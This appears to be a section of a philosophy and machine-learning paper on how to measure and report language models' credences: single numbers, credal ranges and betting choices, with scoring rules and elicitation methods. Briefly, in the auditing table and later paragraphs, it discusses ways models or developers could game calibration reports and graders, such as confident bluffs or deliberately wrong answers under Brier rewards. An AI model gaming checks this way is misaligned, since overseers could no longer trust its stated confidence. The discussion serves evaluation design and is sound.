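On the dispositional account, a model may give 0.45 for one description and 0.65 for an equivalent one when they appear in separate contexts. When a single context includes both descriptions and the fact that they are equivalent, the model must give one number for both. That number must differ from at least one of the separate answers, so at least one of the model's credences is not precise, however stable those answers are.

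Sometimes two wordings describe different bets. A user might take "reaches four figures" to refer to an official count and "at least 1,000 deaths" to the true number. A researcher can make the bets the same by attaching the same settlement rule to both wordings, with the same source and deadline.

### The same four answers on three accounts

Suppose a model gives a claim 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 in three fresh contexts with different wordings. In a fourth context, a researcher asks for the claim and its negation together, and the model gives 0.6 and 0.5. Assume that all the wordings express the same claim, that the model would either buy or sell bets at the rates it gives, and that no other contexts are relevant. Assume also that the credal set ranges from the lowest to the highest of the first three answers. The table applies the three accounts to this invented case.

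| | One credence, measured with noise | Credal set | Dispositional account |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Its credence exceeds 0.5" | true or false, but the answers don't settle which | true of some functions and false of others | not true, because of the context with 0.45 |
| Buying a $1 ticket for $0.50 | right if the credence exceeds 0.5 | permitted by E-admissibility and maximality, ruled out by maximin | fits two of the separate contexts but not the third |
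| 0.6 for the claim and 0.5 for its negation | at least one number is wrong | no single function fits both | the model is irrational |

If the model has a single credence and each answer is a noisy measurement of it, the natural estimate is the average of the three separate answers, 0.55. Their standard deviation is 0.10, so the standard error of the average is about 0.06, and a true value of 0.5 or slightly below is quite possible. This assumes that the three wordings are a fair sample whose errors tend to cancel. If all three pushed the model upwards, averaging would not remove that bias.

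The credal-set account represents the model's credence as a set of probability functions, with no single hidden value to estimate. Some of these functions give the claim a probability above 0.5 and others give it less, so it is indeterminate whether the credence exceeds 0.5. But the range inferred from the model's answers is a guess, because another wording might produce 0.40, and the formal theory doesn't require an agent's answers to reach the ends of its range.

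The dispositional account doesn't require such a guess, because the answers are part of what it represents. It is not true that the model's credence exceeds 0.5, because every function that fits the first context gives the claim 0.45. It is also not true that the credence is 0.5 or less, because other contexts give 0.55 and 0.65. It is true that the credence is between 0.45 and 0.65.

The account also has the odd implication that the model is more confident in the claim than in its negation. The fourth context fits this description because 0.6 is more than 0.5. The other contexts fit it too, because they don't test the negation and Mahtani allows functions that break the probability axioms, such as one that gives the claim 0.45 and the negation 0.3. For a coherent agent, being more confident in a claim than in its negation is the same as having a credence above 0.5 in the claim, but here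 the first description is true of the model and the second is not. Mahtani's optional assumption that some scenario tests every combination of claims would probably remove the oddity, because the model would then have to price a bet on the negation alongside its 0.45 for the claim.

At a credence of 0.55, a ticket that costs 50 cents is worth 5 cents more than its price, so a model with that credence makes a mistake if it refuses the ticket under the first wording. Under the credal set, the expected result of buying ranges from a loss of 5 cents to a gain of 15, so maximin rules out the purchase. On the dispositional account, either choice can be rational, but in any one context the choice has to fit the rate the model names there. If it names 0.65 and then refuses to pay 50 cents, no probability function fits both, provided the model values money in proportion to the amount.

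The joint answer is harder to defend because its rates add up to 1.10, which allows a Dutch book. If the answers are noisy readings, the underlying credence could be a coherent 0.55, with each reported number 0.05 too high. The reported numbers would still be incoherent.

An imprecise probabilist can accept either number alone, but not both together, since 0.6 falls within the claim's range of 0.45 to 0.65 and 0.5 falls within its negation's range of 0.35 to 0.55. E-admissibility, applied to one purchase at a time, would even permit buying the first ticket for 60 cents and the second for 50. As with Elga's bets, the agent avoids the sure loss only if the rule applies to the two purchases together. On Walley's theory, however, 0.6 and 0.5 would be coherent if they were only *selling* prices, because an agent who sells both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out $1. De Finetti's test rules out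 this reading by requiring the same price for buying and selling, but a user who simply asks for two probabilities does not.

On the dispositional account, the fourth context alone makes the model irrational. This standard is severe for a system that answers millions of questions, because one incoherent context counts as much as a thousand. We could soften it by recording how often a model is incoherent and by how much. Andrews and Sarkar's measure would suit this purpose, and here it gives 0.05, because changing each number by that amount would make the pair coherent.

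### Experiments that could separate the accounts

All three accounts can accommodate the separate answers in that example. To choose between them, we need cases where their predictions differ, and each account makes predictions only with an added assumption about how the agent chooses. The mega-set records what a model would do and predicts nothing by itself, but if we assume that the model is rational, we should expect coherence within each context.

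One experiment would repeatedly offer a model, each time in a fresh context, a 40-cent ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true. It would compare a claim with a known chance, such as a fair coin landing heads, with a claim that has little evidence but whose stated probability also averages 0.5. If every credence is precise and the noise comes from how the model turns credences into answers, its choices should be about equally unstable for both claims. If the instability comes from imprecise credences, the model should always buy the ticket on the coin and waver over the other. A defender of the single credence could reasonably reply that noise increases when evidence is scarce, but that makes the two explanations much harder to distinguish. Andrews and Sarkar repeated probability questions, and Smolin and Wilder repeated some decisions after different reasoning, but neither pair made this comparison.

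Offering a model both sides of the same bet would test whether its buying and selling prices differ, as Walley's theory allows. Mahtani's formal account makes no prediction about such a difference, and Smolin and Wilder's one-sided bets don't show whether it exists.

The comparison between asking related questions together and asking them separately has the most evidence. Filbry and colleagues found that models were far more coherent when related questions shared a context, as did Andrews and Sarkar. On the dispositional account, a rational agent would behave this way. An agent with one credence and independent errors should be equally incoherent in both cases, unless it corrects later answers in light of earlier ones. Language models can do this, so the result doesn't refute the single-credence view.

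Varying the order of the questions could help show whether a model has a single credence or just repeats its first answer. Suppose a model gives 0.45 for one wording and 0.65 for another in separate contexts, and a researcher then asks for both in one context. If the model has a single credence near 0.55 and uses it for both answers, they should be near 0.55 in either order. If it repeats its first answer, it will give 0.45 twice in one order and 0.65 twice in the other. Both patterns are coherent within each context, so the dispositional account permits either. In one study, GPT-4o's reported probabilities depended on the order of the questions, but those questions were not paraphrases of each other.

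More evidence should also affect a credal set and reporting noise differently. Many credal sets narrow as relevant evidence accumulates, so the spread of a model's answers should shrink if it reflects such a set, whereas noise in the reporting need not shrink. A researcher could give a model three facts about a patient and then twelve, and compare the spread across the same set of paraphrases. Evidence such as "60 heads in 100 tosses" would be a poor choice because the model could simply copy 0.6. Chen and colleagues tested how closely updates follow Bayes' rule, which is different from testing whether answers to different wordings come closer together.

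White's coin would be a sharper test because its evidence widens a credal set instead of narrowing it. The researcher would choose a claim P about which the model's answers vary widely, describe the painted coin landing with "P" showing, and ask for the probability of heads in fresh contexts. If the model has a credal set and conditions every function in it, its answers about heads should vary as widely as its answers about P. If it has a single credence in P, they should cluster around that number. On the dispositional account, the model may keep answering 0.5 for heads while its answers about P alone still vary, as long as its answers to the two questions match when both are asked in one context. Philosophers have written so much about this example that the researcher would have to disguise it, or the model might repeat an answer it had read.

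## Should a model report a number, a range or the choices it would make?

A developer has to decide what a model should write when a user asks how likely something is, whichever account of credence is right. The easiest change from current practice is to ask the model the question in several wordings and report the average of its answers.

### What averaging gains and loses

Suppose the answers to three wordings are 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65. If the claim is true, their Brier scores are 0.3025, 0.2025 and 0.1225 (lower is better), which average about 0.209. The mean answer, 0.55, scores 0.2025. If the claim is false, the separate answers average about 0.309 and the mean scores 0.3025. The improvement is the same either way. For answers pᵢ with mean m, and a truth value o of 1 or 0,

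average of (pᵢ − o)² = (m − o)² + average of (pᵢ − m)²

The last term is the variance of the answers, here about 0.0067. Averaging therefore always scores better than picking one wording at random, by an amount that depends only on how much the answers differ. A single wording can still score better than the average, as 0.65 would have if the claim was true, but nobody knows in advance which one will.

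For rare events, the choice of averaging method can change the decision. Answers of 2 and 9 per cent have a mean of 5.5 per cent, which is above the relief agency's break-even point of 5 per cent. If the developer averages the logarithms of the odds instead, the result is 4.3 per cent, which is below the break-even point. For Gemini's answers of 3 and 10 per cent, both methods give a figure above 5 per cent.

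It is better to use queries to try new wordings than to repeat the same one. In the earlier example of splitting variance, the wording averages had a variance of 0.0067 and the answers to each wording had a variance of 0.0025. Asking one wording 12 times gives an average with a standard deviation of about 0.083 around the overall mean, because repetition doesn't average out the effect of the wording. Asking 12 wordings once each reduces the standard deviation to about 0.028, if they are a random sample of the possible wordings.

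The average doesn't show whether the answers agreed. Three answers of 0.55 have the same mean as 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65, or as 0.10, 0.65 and 0.90. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, make this point about averaging several versions of a model. Suppose five versions choose among five answers, and each gives 0.8 to a different favourite and 0.05 to each of the others. Every answer then averages 0.2, so a user who sees only the averages can't tell this confident disagreement from a case where none of the versions had a preference.

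### Why no ordinary score rewards an honest range

A range would show the disagreement, but a developer who wants honest ranges needs some way to reward them. The obvious ways of extending the Brier score to ranges fail. If the score uses the midpoint, the width makes no difference, so a forecaster has no reason to report it accurately. If it uses the worst-scoring number in the range, the range from 0.45 to 0.65 scores 0.3025 when the claim is true and 0.4225 when it is false. The single number 0.55 scores 0.2025 and 0.3025, which is better in both cases, so the forecaster should report a single number even when a range would be more honest. If the score uses the best-scoring number, a forecaster who always reports "0 to 1" gets a perfect score.

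Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that no scoring rule is strictly proper for credal sets. Under a strictly proper rule, an honest report would do at least as well as any other under every probability function in the forecaster's set, and better under at least one. If a rule only has to meet the first condition, it must give every report the same score.

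Suppose a claim is either true or false, and a scoring rule never rewards misreporting. A forecaster whose credence is exactly 0.55 then can't gain by reporting the range from 0.45 to 0.65. A forecaster whose credal set is that range can't gain by reporting 0.55, whichever probability in the set is used to calculate the expected scores. One of those probabilities is 0.55, so the two reports must have equal expected scores when the probability is 0.55. The same argument applies to every other number in the range.

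But the range has just two possible scores, one if the claim is true and one if it is false, so its expected score follows a straight line as the probability rises from 0.45 to 0.65. The expected scores of honest single numbers must lie on the same line. Under a rule that strictly rewards honest single numbers, however, those scores follow a curve, such as the Brier score's c(1 − c) for someone who reports their credence c. A rule that is fair to ranges therefore loses the feature that made the Brier score useful, its strict reward for honest single numbers.

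Singh and colleagues summarise earlier work that reached similar conclusions under different conditions. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that a scoring rule must either weaken the incentive for honesty or let more precise forecasts dominate some imprecise ones. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler pointed out in 2015 that such trade-offs can reward false precision. Schoenfield showed in 2017 that any continuous rule either is trivial or fails to calibrate in natural decision contexts.

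These results show that a developer can't train a model to report its credal set simply by replacing the Brier score with a version for ranges. They don't show that credal sets are irrational or that ranges are useless to a reader. The philosopher Jason Konek, among others, has treated the lack of a matching score as a feature of imprecision itself.

### Paying for a range with a decision

The proof assumes that the forecaster has no way to choose between reports when the functions in its set disagree. Singh and colleagues suggest that whoever will use the forecast should supply a rule for choosing. The user announces how they will combine the functions, for example by averaging them or by looking at the worst case. The user then acts on the report and pays the forecaster a fixed fee plus a share of what the decision earns.

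With a fixed rule, this means that a forecaster can't do better than reporting honestly, but may do equally well with a dishonest report. If the relief agency always acts on the midpoint, a forecaster whose range is 3 to 10 per cent earns just as much by reporting 6.5 per cent. In Singh and colleagues' solution, the user draws the weights at random after receiving the report, and the forecaster knows only how likely each weighting is. Since the user might act on any value in the reported range, including either end, misreporting an end can lead to a decision that the forecaster considers worse.

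The decision must also have enough options to distinguish different ranges. An agency that can only stock the warehouse or leave it empty will do the same thing at 6 per cent as at 10, so its choice can't reveal the upper end. A choice of how many tonnes to stock might reveal more. The forecaster must also adopt the user's weights when judging its own reports. Singh and colleagues prove that honest elicitation is possible, but they leave applications to machine learning for future work.

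Mixing bets get at the range without asking for it. Schmidt (2019), in *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets*, gives an agent three ways to win a prize. For a number q that the researcher sets, the agent can take

- a chance q of the prize if the claim is true,
- a chance 1 − q of the prize if the claim is false, or
- a chance q(1 − q) of the prize whatever happens.

Let q be 0.5. Someone with a credence of 0.55 has a 27.5 per cent chance of winning by betting on the claim, 22.5 per cent by betting against it and 25 per cent by taking the third option, so they bet on the claim. An agent who follows maximin with a range from 0.45 to 0.65 compares the worst cases, which are 22.5, 17.5 and 25 per cent respectively, and takes the third option.

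An agent with a single credence never strictly prefers the third option, whatever q is. The maximin agent prefers it whenever 1 − q is between 0.45 and 0.65, so a researcher can find both ends of the range by varying q. Schmidt proves that, for several other kinds of agent who dislike unknown chances, the values at which they mix lie inside their range but may not cover all of it.

In a small laboratory experiment, Schmidt offered people such bets on an Ellsberg urn, the German stock exchange and another participant's move in a prisoner's dilemma. The ranges were widest for the urn colour with an unknown share and narrowest for the colour with a known share. They shrank after participants saw more draws from the urn. The ranges for the stock exchange and the other player's move were almost as wide as those for the unknown colour.

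A researcher could offer a language model the same choices, but the method detects imprecision only in an agent that dislikes it. Someone who bets on a whim, as Mahtani describes, could bet on the claim one day and against it the next without ever wanting the third option, so Schmidt's test would wrongly classify them as precise.

### Asking for lower and upper probabilities

The easiest way to get a range from a model is to ask for one. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) asked models for the smallest plausible probability and the largest defensible probability for each possible answer to a question. If the lower probabilities added up to more than 1, the software prompted the model again. The paper's score for overall imprecision is 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities, so four answers with lower probabilities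 of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 give a score of 0.2.

Yang and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task in which GPT-5-mini had to use examples to work out a rule for scrambling words. Randomly changing some letters to lower case created several acceptable answers. When they increased this noise but kept the number of examples fixed, the uncertainty in the model's single stated numbers rose, but the imprecision of its ranges barely changed. When they added examples instead, the imprecision fell along with the model's errors, while the uncertainty in its single numbers stayed high.

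A credal set should shrink this way as evidence accumulates. But the result concerns ranges that the model wrote on request, and it doesn't show that the spread of the model's answers to different wordings would shrink too.

On real questions, asking for ranges helped some models more than others. Yang and colleagues measured how often each method assigned more uncertainty to a wrong answer than to a right one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, GPT-5 scored 86.2 per cent with stated ranges and 85.9 per cent with a single stated confidence, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.6 and 73.3 per cent. Part of Gemini's gain may come from having to consider several answers, since it scored 76.5 per cent when asked for four candidate answers with ordinary probabilities.

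Yang and colleagues also built ranges from the smallest and largest numbers in five runs of the same model. These ranges did best for GPT-5 on each of the three question sets without ambiguous items. For Gemini, they were among the weaker methods on one of the sets, at 59.8 per cent. Stated ranges were more reliable, and they take about as much computation as asking for a single confidence, whereas the five-run version needs five samples.

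Another of their prompts asks for the most the model would pay for a $1 ticket on each answer, with prices that must add up to exactly $1. They name it after De Finetti, and it was their best method for spotting ambiguous questions. It differs from De Finetti's own test because the model never risks having to sell at its price. The prices also can't provide evidence of coherence, since the software rejects any that don't add up to $1.

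These tests show that imprecise answers are more often wrong. A range could therefore help sort answers by reliability without containing the model's actual accuracy. If a model gives "0.8 to 0.9" to its most reliable answers and "0.5 to 0.9" to its least reliable, it will sort them well even if only 60 per cent of the most reliable ones are right.

### Why the span of answers keeps growing

Instead of asking the model for a range, a developer could report the lowest and highest answers across several wordings of the question. However, each added wording can only widen this span or leave it unchanged. If the answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, the span will average about 0.17 for three wordings, 0.31 for ten and 0.50 for a hundred. A reported range of "0.45 to 0.65" from three wordings may therefore be narrow because so few were tried.

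Because the span grows as a researcher tries more wordings, it is also a poor estimate of a credal set, whose width doesn't depend on how many times the researcher asks. With enough wordings, one odd answer could widen the span to nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

A better choice is a range whose width stabilises as the number of wordings increases, such as the range that contains the middle 80 per cent of the answers. For the same bell curve, that width approaches about 0.26, whereas the uncertainty about the average shrinks towards zero. After a hundred wordings, a developer might know that the average answer is 0.55 to within about 0.02, while individual wordings still commonly produce 0.45 or 0.65. Developers should therefore state which range they are reporting, how many wordings they used and how they chose them.

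### Credal Large Language Models

Manchingal and colleagues build the range from several versions of one model instead of several wordings of one question. They train five adapters for a small open model. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that adjust the model while its original weights stay fixed. The five adapters learn from the same training data but differ in their size, which parts of the model they adjust, how fast they learn and which examples they happen to see more than once.

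Each of the five adapters assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question. The credal set contains these five probability functions and all their weighted averages, so an answer's range runs from the lowest to the highest probability any adapter gives it.

The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every other answer. If the ranges are 0.55 to 0.70 for A, 0.20 to 0.35 for B and less than 0.15 for everything else, it answers A. If B's upper probability rises to 0.60, it returns both A and B as answers it can't rule out. This rule is stricter than E-admissibility or maximality and uses only the ranges, so it would miss the kind of agreement that the overlapping ranges obscured in the snow example.

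When answers are free text, the adapters' answers may differ only in spelling. For a question about what families make for Diwali, the probability that the answer begins with "special" varied from 0.03 to 0.94 across the adapters, largely because some gave more probability to the capitalized form. Manchingal and colleagues therefore group complete answers that all five adapters classify as having the same meaning, and apply the rule to the groups. The search can't generate every possible answer, so the method adds the probability of the remaining ones to every group's upper probability, which makes the system more cautious when the search has explored less.

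Manchingal and colleagues tested the method with versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen that have 7 to 9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the system committed to an answer 73 to 91 per cent of the time, and 89 to 98 per cent of those answers were right. When they replaced the passage for a set of conversational questions with the wrong one, the system committed on 4–8 per cent of the questions, down from 31–48 per cent, without anyone having to set a confidence threshold.

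Most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from training five adapters, not from keeping their disagreement. For the Gemma model, Manchingal and colleagues compared the credal method with a plain average of the same adapters, scoring each on the 80 per cent of questions where its confidence was highest. The credal method scored 85.0 per cent against the average's 84.5 on the conversational questions, and 91.5 against 92.0 on trivia questions with a supporting passage. The gains were larger, about 8 points, for Llama on one set of questions and Qwen on another. The stronger argument for the credal method is that it needs no tuned threshold to decide when to answer.

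The ranges also leave out some important kinds of uncertainty. All five adapters share the original model's weights, so they can all make the same mistake. They also receive the same prompt, so the range shows how sensitive an answer is to the details of training, not to the wording of the question. The five disagreeing functions belong to five slightly different models, and whether they represent the credal state of any one model depends on which system has the credence.

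### Checking a range against what happens

To check a range, a developer has to collect many claims with similar ranges and see whether the share that comes true falls within them. Suppose a model gives about 0.6 to 0.7 to each of 200 claims. If 130 are true, the frequency is 65 per cent and the range passes. If 150 are true, the frequency is 75 per cent, which is fair evidence that the upper end is too low. A frequency of 72 per cent would not be, because chance alone typically moves the frequency by about 3 points in a sample of this size. When the ranges vary, the frequency should lie between the average lower and average upper probabilities.

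Manchingal and colleagues ran a check of this kind on their multiple-choice results, sorting the answers into 30 groups by confidence. The ranges contained the observed accuracy in 24 of the 30 groups. Most of the misses were in the most confident groups, where the five adapters agreed slightly more than they should have.

A model can pass the check by giving the range 0 to 1 every time, so the developer also has to report how wide the ranges are. Passing with narrow ranges is an achievement, but it doesn't show that the model's credences are imprecise, because a forecaster with a single, well-calibrated credence would also pass if it reported a range from 0.1 below that credence to 0.1 above it.

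### Reporting choices

On the dispositional account, a developer might report what the model would do. The developer could offer the model a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, at several prices and in many fresh contexts, and publish the share of contexts in which it buys at each price. The table shows such a report for three invented models. Each faces the same three wordings and buys whenever the rate it would name is above the price.

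| Price of the ticket | Rates of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 | Rate of 0.55 every time | Rates of 0.10, 0.65 and 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 40 cents | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 50 cents | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| 60 cents | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| 70 cents | 0% | 0% | 33% |

The average would be 0.55 for all three models. The table shows that the first model's choices vary at prices between 45 and 65 cents, the second always makes the same choice at a given price, and the third would sometimes refuse a ticket at 20 cents. Readers can also calculate the average from a full report. If the prices ran evenly from 0 to $1, the average share of purchases would equal the average rate.

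Even a full report of this kind omits which choices the model makes in the same context, which is part of Mahtani's mega-set. Suppose a model gives 0.45 for a claim and 0.55 for its negation in one context, and 0.65 and 0.35 in another. Each pair adds up to 1, so the model is rational by Mahtani's standard. A second model gives 0.45 and 0.35 in one context and 0.65 and 0.55 in the other, which leaves it open to a Dutch book in both. At every price, the two models buy tickets on the claim equally often, and tickets on the negation equally often. The report can distinguish them only if it includes pairs of choices from the same context.

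The other drawback is the number of queries. Testing five prices in 20 wordings takes 100 queries for one claim, and the shares are still rough. If the true share is 50 per cent, a sample of 20 wordings will typically miss it by about 11 percentage points. Asking for one rate in each wording takes only 20 queries, but the report then records stated probabilities, and readers have to assume that the model would bet on them.

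### Confidence targets

Exams that subtract points for wrong answers use a similar idea, and a developer can apply it to a model with a single choice per question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some target t. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. With confidence c in its best answer, the model expects

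c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

points from giving it, which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 50 per cent, 3 at 75 per cent and 9 at 90 per cent. A model that tries to score well and answers at the first two targets but not the third has shown that its confidence is between 75 and 90 per cent, without ever stating a number.

The proposal is aimed at tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for a mistake or an "I don't know", so a guess never scores worse than admitting ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examines ten widely used tests and finds that nine score answers this way, while the other gives at most partial credit for admitting ignorance. The paper recommends adding explicit targets to these main tests instead of creating new ones for honesty, which developers could ignore. This seems right, because the incentives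 in tests that decide a model's public ranking easily outweigh one that applies only in a specialist test.

An agent with a credal set might compare the target with its lower probability. Manchingal and colleagues derive a rule for when a wrong answer loses κ points, under which the system should answer only if its lower probability is at least κ/(1 + κ). When κ is t/(1 − t), this threshold equals t. A model that follows maximin and has a range from 70 to 90 per cent would therefore decline to answer at a target of 75 per cent, even though the midpoint of its range is 80 per cent. A refusal doesn't show whether the model has a single credence below the target or a range whose lower end is below it.

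Later studies test whether models respond to stated penalties at all. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varies the penalty for a wrong answer while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed, and asks the model for a numerical confidence along with its answer. With a penalty of 4 points, for example, the break-even confidence is 80 per cent, so a model that states 70 per cent should abstain. A single response can therefore show whether the model's decision matches its stated confidence, although Kumaran and colleagues found that the wording of the instruction can also affect whether a model abstains.

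Training a model to answer only when its confidence meets a target can still involve having it report a number. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training as unstable when the target is picked at random for each question. Its method instead has the model state a confidence p, treats the model as answering whenever p is at least the target, and averages the reward over all targets.

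Multiplying all the points at target t by 1 − t keeps the penalty finite, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. Averaged over targets spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that states p earns p − p²/2 if it is right and −p²/2 if it is wrong. Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − p)² and −p², which is a point for being right, minus the Brier score. On this scale, training a model to state honest numbers is therefore the same as training it to make good choices at every target at once.

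*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) also trains models on correctness combined with the Brier score, and considers whether this could encourage deliberately wrong answers. A model that gives an answer it knows is wrong and states a confidence of 0 gets a perfect Brier score but 0 points in total. If it instead gives an answer and truthfully states its confidence c, it expects c − c(1 − c), or c², points. This is never negative and is highest for the answer the model considers most likely, so the model has no reason to answer wrongly on purpose.

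### What a reader can use

The relief agency knows its break-even point, so it can decide from a single number. A range helps only when that number is close to the break-even point. If the agency breaks even at 5 per cent and the model reports 3 to 10 per cent, the decision could go either way, and calling someone in the region may be more useful than querying the model again. An agency with a break-even point of 30 per cent can ignore the range, because every value in it favours keeping the money.

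People interpret words for probability inconsistently. Ulmer and colleagues review experiments in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 per cent, with an average of 42. People also took the same words to imply a higher probability when the event was more serious. A number avoids much of this ambiguity, and in several experiments people liked to receive numbers even though they preferred to give their own estimates in words.

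However, listeners usually treat a round figure such as 50 as approximate and one such as 52 as exact. An average of 0.548 over 20 wordings should therefore be reported to the user as "about 55 per cent". A range such as "45 to 65 per cent" makes the lack of precision even clearer. Some readers, though, struggle with numbers of any kind.

A developer may worry that users will trust a model less if it admits uncertainty. In research that Ulmer and colleagues cite, confident speakers were more persuasive at first but lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong, while people kept more of their trust in speakers who had hedged. The speakers were people who hedged mainly in words, so the finding is encouraging for ranges but isn't direct evidence about them. To test this directly, a developer would have to show users the same forecast as a number and as a range and compare their decisions.

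Choice shares would be hard to present to the public. In "the model would buy at 40 cents in 67 per cent of contexts", readers could mistake either number for the probability of the event, but the more prominent one, 67 per cent, is only the share of contexts in which the model would buy. A user with known costs would be better off with a direct statement, such as "in 14 of 20 wordings, the forecast was high enough to justify stocking the warehouse". The agency would learn from this how much the advice depends on phrasing, but not how likely the fighting is.

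### What a developer can train and audit

Single numbers have a clear advantage for training, because a developer can apply the Brier score to any question with a known answer. A developer who wants ranges can compute them from several adapters or wordings, so the model can't misreport them, but someone still has to choose the adapters or wordings.

The main options for one claim differ a good deal in cost and in how someone could manipulate them.

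| Report | Queries | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| One stated number | 1 | choose the wording that gives a convenient answer |
| Average over 20 wordings | 20 | choose wordings that all lean the same way |
| Stated range | 1 | widen it until it passes every frequency check |
| Middle 80 per cent of answers to 20 wordings | 20 | use nearly identical wordings to make it narrow |
| Purchases at five prices in 20 wordings | 100 | train the model to match its bets to a number it has just written |

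An auditor can prevent most of this by drawing the wordings at random from a large pool after the developer has finished training. The last trick is harder to catch, but the consistency that Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues trained into small models carried over less well to unfamiliar kinds of decisions. An auditor should therefore include choices that don't look like bets, such as whether to recommend a medical test. Confidence targets also have a weakness, because in many tests another language model marks the answers, and it sometimes marks a confident bluff as correct.

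A developer doesn't have to collect every kind of report separately. By asking the model for a probability twenty times, each time in a fresh context with different wording, the developer can compute an average, a middle range and the share of answers above any user's break-even point. These answers don't show whether the model would act on the probabilities it states. To test that, the developer could give the model the actual choices for a small random sample of claims and publish how often its choices conflict with its stated probabilities.
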